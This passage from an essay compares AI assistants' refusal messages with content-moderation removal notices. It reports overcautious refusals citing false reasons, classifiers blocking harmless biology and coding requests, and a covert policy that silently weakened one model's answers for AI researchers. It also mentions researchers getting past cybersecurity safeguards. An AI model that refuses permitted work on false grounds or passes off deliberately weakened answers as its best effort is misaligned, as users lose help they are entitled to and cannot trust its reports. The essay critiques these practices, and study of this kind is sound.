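An audit of refusals gives more systematic grounds for doubting the reasons models give. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. In the first run, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 166 times and gave the length of the text as a reason in 103 cases. The researchers later cut such texts to about 19,000 characters and tried again. The models still refused some of them on grounds of length, although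 they had repeated many longer texts. Other refusals cited copyright, but Wikipedia's licence allows copying with attribution.

The same audit recorded messages from outside the model. GPT-5's programming interface returned an error saying OpenAI had "limited access to this content for safety reasons". The Chinese company DeepSeek returned "Content Exists Risk" and labelled the request invalid, though the researchers had formatted it correctly. OpenAI's message is vague, but it is probably accurate, unlike the more specific excuse about length. A company that wants to give specific, true reasons should take them from the filter's record instead of having the model infer them.

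### The hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. If its classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no switch to Opus.

Anthropic treated requests about building advanced language models differently. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the model's system card, a safety document. Fable would keep answering these requests, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective, and this would "not be visible to the user". The methods included altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it answered, and making small trained changes to the model itself. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early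 prototypes had made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Those few organisations could have been heavily affected. If all the affected traffic had come from them and each had sent only an average number of requests, at least 30 per cent (0.03 ÷ 0.1) of their requests would have received a weakened answer. They probably use Claude much more than average, which would make the share smaller.

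The backlash began within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to block requests openly, even if its filters were frustrating. But in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he argued that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" is misaligned, and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier here too. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly.

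The next day Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy. Users would now see when a flagged request fell back to Opus 4.8, and developers building Claude into other products through the API would receive a reason.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation for originally making the safeguard invisible. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It could target an invisible one more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives. The reasoning is that someone who sees a block can reword the request until it gets through, while someone who doesn't know about the block gets no such feedback. To stop the rewording, the developer has to block similar wordings as well, some of which will come from people with harmless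 purposes.

The argument has some force, but it ignores how much harm each mistake can do. A researcher who gets a visible refusal can ask elsewhere, but one who unknowingly gets bad advice might abandon a promising method or publish a misleading test of the model. Outsiders also couldn't have checked the claim of very few false positives, because the people affected wouldn't have known to complain. And since Anthropic had announced the policy but wouldn't reveal when it applied, any AI researcher who got an ordinary poor answer could suspect the policy was the cause, as social media users do with shadowbanning.

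The visible notice addressed the secrecy, but critics still objected to the restriction itself. Willison thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusal altogether. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

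Anthropic has also given several reasons for the restriction. In the system card, it cites the danger of speeding up AI development at companies with weaker safeguards. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also cited its ban on using Claude to build competing systems and the need to protect America's lead in AI chips. Its documentation for developers mentions only the ban on building competing models. A developer who reads the documentation sees a commercial rule and may never learn of the safety argument, which might have been more persuasive.

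### More visible blocks, then fewer

Anthropic warned at the time of the reversal that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Its filters were already very broad. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that on 10 June the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, though Fable later answered it normally.

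In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable than for earlier models. It published the explanation on 30 June, after US export controls had led it to suspend the model for more than two weeks. Amazon researchers had found a way round the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

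The safety margin makes a notice harder to word. In its sample explanation for developers, Anthropic writes that the request "could enable cyber harm". Someone debugging their own program may read this as an accusation, even though Anthropic would consider the request probably safe. The company could add that it blocks many harmless requests in this area to catch the dangerous ones. That would be true, and it would attribute the limitation to the system, as the people who used AI for mental health support preferred.

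The largest improvement came from changing which requests were blocked, which helped users who had been blocked unnecessarily more than any rewording of the notice could have. Anthropic had launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked. With advice from experts inside and outside the company, it then rewrote the classifier's rules, described the harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) reports that the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's testing. If the new classifier still catches everything Anthropic wants to block, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks was unnecessary by the company's present standard.

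Fable should now answer more questions about symptoms, lab results and clinical work, but it still falls back for virology, toxicology and molecular design. The nurse's question about paracetamol is both clinical and toxicological, so Fable could plausibly either answer it or fall back.

### What a blocked user is told now

The table sets the parts of a complete notice against what Anthropic describes in its help pages and developer documentation.

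| Part | In Claude's apps | On the API |
|---|---|---|
| Fact of the decision | A notice that the model has switched | A response marked "refusal", or a marker where another model takes over |
| Rule | A help page lists the restricted areas | One of five categories, or none |
| Offending passage | None mentioned | None |
| Reasoning | On the help page | A short explanation, or none |
| Who decided | The help page mentions automated checks, and a label names the model that answered | Fields name the model that declined and the one that answered |
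| Consequence | The conversation stays on the less capable model until the user switches back | Some refusals cost money |
| Next step | Edit and retry, or use another model | Retry on another model, or change the prompt |
| Appeal route | None for a single request | Contact support, in one category |

The five API categories are cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a general category for everything else. When a refusal fits none of them, both the category and the explanation are empty. These labels are more informative than GPT-5's error message in 2025 but still broad. The sample explanation mostly repeats the category, much like YouTube's reply to the history video-maker.

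Failing to identify the passage that triggered a block matters more here than in a removal notice, because the user may never have seen that passage. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Anthropic says that editing the previous message often helps, but that would not fix a problem on page 40 of an attached report.

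On the API, the reason for a block also goes to the developer. Anthropic advises developers to display it, but a customer using a bank's chatbot sees it only if the bank does so. Fallback to a second model isn't automatic on the API either, so developers have to set it up. Once a conversation has fallen back, later requests that allow fallback can go straight to the second model for about an hour. Those later answers don't carry the marker that shows where one model took over from another, although each still includes the name of the model that wrote it.

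In the apps, automatic model switching is on by default. If a user turns it off, a blocked request pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message or send it to a less capable model. Research on reactance supports giving people this choice.

A fallback's usefulness depends on the gap between the models. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 per cent, Fable 84.3 per cent and Opus 4.8 82.7 per cent. Fable's score includes the roughly one-fifth of trials in which a safety refusal led to a switch to Opus 4.8. A programmer might hardly notice the switch on tasks like these, but someone designing a drug would lose much more. The label tells users about the switch but doesn't show what the stronger model would have added.

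The part of the system most like a penalty is the charge for some refusals. Anthropic bills API users for requests it blocks before any output if they fall under biology, competing models or extraction of reasoning. It does this to discourage large-scale probing of the safeguards, and it chose the categories in which it measures the fewest false positives. But users also pay when the filter blocks a harmless request in these categories by mistake.

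### Retrying, reporting and appealing

Most of what Anthropic offers a blocked user is not an appeal.

Editing and retrying sends a new request to the same classifier, which may get the user an answer. A fallback also gets the user an answer, but in both cases the original decision stands without review. The "Send feedback" button comes closer to a review because it lets people report a mistaken block. Anthropic uses these reports to narrow its safeguards, which may help later users, but it doesn't promise the sender a reply or a review of the request.

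The closest thing to an appeal covers one narrow case in the API. If the classifier flags a request as an attempt to extract Claude's reasoning, and the request is still declined after the developer rewords it, Anthropic suggests contacting support with the request's identification number. Staff can use that number to find the exact decision, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they can reverse it.

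Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* also describes two verification programmes that the company runs. People with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply to the Cyber Verification Program for fewer restrictions on security work, though it doesn't yet cover Opus 5.5. Organisations that do legitimate life sciences research can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program for access to Anthropic's most capable models for internal research. Both programmes assess the applicant, not the decision to block a request, so they work more like a licence than an appeal. They solve a problem that an appeal about a single request might not, because a classifier can't check someone's profession from a sentence in a chat. But a nurse with one question is unlikely to apply, and the life sciences programme is for research organisations.

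This arrangement falls short by the standards of procedural justice theory, though appeals did not make moderation seem fairer in Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios's experiment. A quick answer from another model may be more useful to most people than a review that takes days. Users who need the stronger model and whose requests the filter keeps misclassifying have the best case for a real appeal.

### The companies' written rules

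Some companies publish rules for how their models should decline. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) instructs its models to follow requests unless they fall into categories that require a refusal or a "safe completion". In safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5, OpenAI judges whether the answer is safe instead of whether the request looks harmful. A model trained this way may comply with only part of a request, either openly or without telling the user.

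Under the Model Spec, the assistant should also explain respectfully why it can't comply, and refer to its own rules instead of assuming bad intentions. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that many refusals moralise. When OpenAI announced an earlier version of the Model Spec, it said it intended the document to cover all the reasons its models should refuse. If it does, a refusal could name the relevant section, as a good removal notice names the rule. Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app mostly cover what the assistant shouldn't produce, not how it should word a refusal.

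Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons for declining. But it should be open about the fact that it is declining, and should not pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best effort. Five months later, Anthropic's hidden restriction on Fable produced such answers. The constitution covers the model's own conduct, and the weakening came from safeguards Anthropic had added around the model, but a user could not have told the difference from reading the answer.

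## Where the comparison between a removed post and a declined request breaks down

The case for modelling refusals on removal notices is a short argument:

1. Explanations help people whose posts a platform has removed.
2. People whose requests an assistant has declined are like them in the relevant ways.
3. So explanations will help people whose requests an assistant has declined.

How far the first premise holds depends on what "help" means. On Reddit, explanations were associated with higher fairness ratings and fewer later removals, but the field experiments provide clearer evidence for telling people that their content was removed than for telling them why.

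Researchers can also test the conclusion directly, as Nahar and colleagues did for satisfaction. For other outcomes, such as whether people understand a refusal and know what to do next, the argument still depends on the second premise, which could fail in four ways.

### Trying again

On a platform, a second rule-breaking post counts as recidivism because moderators can see that it breaks the rule. A second request to an assistant is harder to judge. Suppose Maya and Tom each ask an assistant how to get into a locked phone, and it declines. Maya replies that the phone belonged to her mother, who died last month, and that she wants the photographs on it. Tom, who has taken his girlfriend's phone, types the same sentence. A researcher who counted both replies as repeat violations would treat Maya's honest clarification as misconduct, but counting neither would make Tom look compliant.

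Maya, whose relative has died, and Tom, who has a harmful purpose, make the same request in identical words. If the assistant explains that some companies give relatives access to a dead customer's account once they prove the death, Maya has a way forward and Tom has gained nothing. Instead of recidivism, researchers should therefore measure how fully the assistant has met the needs of people with a harmless purpose by the end of the conversation, and how much harmful detail it has given people with a harmful one. The number of messages matters too, since an assistant that makes Maya explain herself six times has served her badly.

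Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, come close to the first measure. They took 398 requests that sounded harmful and gave each a harmless purpose. For example, one user who asked how to impersonate a celebrity on Instagram was taking a course in social media marketing. For each request, they listed the harmless information the user needed, an average of 18 items. They then simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models. In some, the user clarified the purpose at least once. In the others, the user only objected, reworded the request or made remarks such as "I see, okay".

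The table shows the results for three of the models. Usefulness is the percentage of the checklist that the model covered. Harmfulness is the score of the worst reply in the conversation, from 1 to 5, where 4 or more counts as harmful.

| Model | Measure | First reply only | Whole conversation, no clarification | Whole conversation, with clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Usefulness | 20.2 | 28.5 | 49.9 |
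| | Harmfulness | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Usefulness | 31.4 | 42.8 | 65.4 |
| | Harmfulness | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Usefulness | 30.6 | 49.6 | 75.2 |
| | Harmfulness | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

When users explained their purpose, the model's next reply covered about 16 percentage points more of the checklist than its average reply, but it covered 7 points less when they challenged the refusal without adding information. Asking about the user's purpose when declining could therefore help honest people more than only defending the rule, because people who feel misjudged may otherwise start by arguing.

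Harmfulness also rose, partly because a longer conversation has more chances to contain a bad reply. For Qwen, three-quarters of the increase (1.8 of 2.4 points) occurred even when users clarified nothing. For Claude Haiku, a third did (0.2 of 0.6 points). A model that becomes more permissive whenever a user keeps talking needs a different fix from one that responds to new information.

All the simulated users had harmless purposes, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much help the models would have given users who lied about theirs. A model with only the text would presumably treat Maya and Tom alike.

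Counting exact repeats in records of real conversations is a simpler measure because it doesn't require guessing anyone's motives. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots to write stories, found that after a refusal, 17 per cent of sensitive prompts repeated the same text, compared with 8 per cent after other replies. Someone who resends the same words isn't clarifying or disguising anything. They may think the refusal was a fluke, or it may have given them nothing they could use to revise the request. If giving better reasons for refusals helps, exact repeats should become rarer.

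### Evasion

A reason precise enough to help Maya could also help Tom. Many platforms hid their rules at first because they worried about this, and they had grounds to. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of messages on a gaming platform, found that a small number of users sent most of the harmful messages and kept looking for ways past the filter. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024) raises the same concern about systems that step in before a person posts, and adds that some people might treat them as a game.

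But withholding the reason gives only limited protection. Some of the Roblox users tried variations on a blocked message, and they only needed to know that the message had failed. To keep them from knowing this, a company would have to hide the block as well, as Anthropic briefly did with Claude Fable 5. Participants in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) thought that secrecy eroded trust, left users confused about decisions or unaware of them, and made it harder for outside experts to suggest improvements.

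Because harmful messages are concentrated among a few users, a company could act against accounts that keep sending them instead of withholding reasons from everyone. The Roblox study criticises moderation that judges each message separately and ignores the sender's history. For an assistant, however, using that history would mean tracking people across private conversations, and a false positive could then count against an honest user for weeks.

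The risk of giving a reason also depends on whether anyone checks what the user does with it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) argues that disclosing every reason for denying access to a computer system can help an attacker probe it, but that people denied benefits should hear every reason. Otherwise they may fix one problem, reapply and be turned down for another. Full disclosure is fairly safe for benefits because an agency can verify an applicant's income or assets, whereas an assistant can't verify that Maya's mother has died.

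It therefore matters whether a refusal specifies who could get the answer or what has been left out. If an assistant says "I could answer this for a nurse," people may claim to be nurses. "I've left out the dose" gives a dishonest person nothing to lie about, and an honest person can continue without the dose or look it up. Similarly, the Reddit user who blacks out the landlord's address removes the harm, whatever their motives.

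The remaining trade-off depends on how many honest people ask, and on how bad one mistake would be. A precise reason is worth giving when:

honest users × extra share helped × benefit to each > dishonest users × extra share who succeed × harm done by each

Suppose an assistant declines requests from 1,000 people, 990 of them honest. Suppose also that giving a precise reason helps another 30 per cent of the honest people get an acceptable answer, but lets another 20 per cent of the dishonest people succeed. The reason then helps 297 honest people and 2 dishonest ones, so it is worth giving unless each dishonest person who succeeds does about 150 times as much harm as an honest person's answer does good. If only 500 of the 1,000 are honest, the reason helps 150 honest people and 100 dishonest ones, and it stops being worth giving once that harm is 1.5 times the good.

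For rude jokes, song lyrics or most medical questions, including the nurse's about paracetamol, the benefit of giving a precise reason should easily outweigh the risk. The risk is likely to be greater for requests that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, because a single success could kill thousands of people. It is also greater when someone is trying to find out how the safeguards work, because the precise reason is what they want. In these cases an assistant can still say that it is declining and name the published category, while leaving out what triggered the decision.

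### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A moderator who cites Rule 4 has usually applied Rule 4, even if the notice is stock text. It is much less certain that a language model's stated reason for declining is the real one. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process works. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that when a model doesn't reason before it answers, the decision to refuse is made before the first word, so any reason it gives comes after the decision. In four open models that do reason first, they found that the reasoning text affected the outcome. A reason taken from that text is therefore more likely to be the real one.

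Research on models' explanations of other decisions gives a mixed picture. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had 18 models make decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease, then had other models predict the answers for slightly different patients, with and without the explanation. They scored the explanations as follows:

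share of the possible gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30 per cent. The models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations were more useful than those written by other models, even stronger ones, so they seem to contain some self-knowledge. But 5 to 15 per cent of explanations misled every observer. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. A model could likewise cite a principle when it declines one person's request and ignore that principle when the next person asks.

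Smaller models do worse on a more basic test. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between options and to name what a rejected option lacked. The text in front of the model contradicted about 32 per cent of the specific complaints. Adding the supposedly missing fact changed the models' choices more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but this result didn't hold in every version of the experiment.

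Asking a model to explain itself afterwards may not help either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify a teenager's writing and then explained their mistakes, and the most biased model described its own bias most fluently.

Two studies look at refusals specifically. One, *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil 2026), asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, most of them in three wordings, and then sent the requests in a fresh conversation. The predictions were right 80 to 96 per cent of the time. For requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, accuracy fell to between 56 and 79 per cent. That is barely better than always guessing the more common outcome for each request, which would be right about 67 per cent of the time because the models treated most of these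 requests the same way in two wordings out of three. An honest user would also benefit most from a reliable reason on these borderline requests.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, asked a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to describe how it handled certain kinds of request, such as those that elicit hate speech. A second model then wrote requests that, according to the description, Llama should refuse. Llama refused only 36 per cent of them. After the researchers trained Llama to give descriptions that matched its behaviour, the figure was 92 per cent. They had to guard against descriptions such as "be safe", which are hard to fault but give users no information. The improvement is encouraging, but it concerns descriptions of general rules, and neither study tested whether the reason a model gave for a particular refusal had caused it.

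The problem is worst when a separate classifier acts, because the assistant took no part in the decision. Li and colleagues found that a filter had blocked the request in 2 per cent of their 3,200 cases, and in those cases the models produced no refusal. If the user then asks the assistant what went wrong, it can only guess. Arunkumar's experiments suggest that such guesses might often be wrong. He had 20 models explain denials made by separate rule systems, such as the eligibility rules for American public housing, and checked whether a person who changed what the explanation cited could then succeed. When several rules had each been enough for a denial, a strong open model, Gemma-4-31B, passed this test 97 per cent of the time if it could read the rules and 58 per cent if it couldn't. For public housing, its score fell from 100 per cent with the rules to 15 per cent without them.

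A true reason for a refusal can be useless if it leaves out other reasons. In one case, a family applying for public housing has too much in assets and also owns a suitable home. Either fact disqualifies the family, but a model's explanation includes only the assets. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be turned down over the home. An explanation works only if it includes at least one fact from every independent reason. Asking for every rule behind the denial improved the results of all 14 open models that had much room to improve. Human moderators can also leave out reasons, such as by citing Rule 4 without mentioning that the post also breaks Rule 7.

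Refused users therefore resemble moderated users only if the reason they get is true and complete enough to act on. Developers can test this by removing the detail the assistant cited and sending the request again. If the assistant still refuses, the reason was false or incomplete. Dai and colleagues did much the same with the Wikipedia texts that models had called too long. A false reason may well be worse than none, because it leads honest people to fix the wrong thing.

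### A private conversation

Usually only the user sees a refusal, and the user has no community to rejoin, but people can still feel judged. Some of the mental health users Tang and colleagues interviewed felt insulted or under surveillance when an assistant treated them as a risk.

The table sorts some of the platform findings by whether they survive this change of setting.

| Finding about removals | Does it still apply to refusals? |
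|---|---|
| Bystanders who saw public explanations went on to post more | No. Nobody else sees the refusal. |
| Users who lost several posts improved most | Doubtful. Each removal may bring a ban closer, but most single refusals carry no penalty. |
| Some users post less after a removal | Only with care. Someone who asks less may be discouraged, have found the answer or be using another model. |
| Warnings reduced later violations | Mainly where the user wouldn't otherwise know of the restriction, as with a hidden omission or a switch of model. An open refusal is already a warning. |
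| People want to know which passage was at fault | Yes. They need this to correct a request as much as a post. |
| Reasoned notices went with better behaviour when there was a clear remedy | Probably, since the user can try the remedy in the next message. |
| Fair ratings and thoughtful replies didn't reliably predict later conduct | Yes. Nothing about this depends on a community. |

Stock text may do more damage in a refusal than in a removal notice because the conversation continues. A Reddit user might see the same notice twice in a month, while someone using an assistant can see the same refusal three times in two minutes. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that users either escalated or gave up when refusals were repeated word for word. It recommends treating a refusal as the start of a repair, by acknowledging the person's point of view and then offering a way forward.

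The assistant can also ask a clarifying question before it decides, which moderators rarely do before removing a post. The people Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted such questions, as well as responses that varied with the level of risk, though they recognised that this would involve trade-offs. Research on removal notices can offer little guidance on how to word a clarifying question, because people receive a notice only after the decision.
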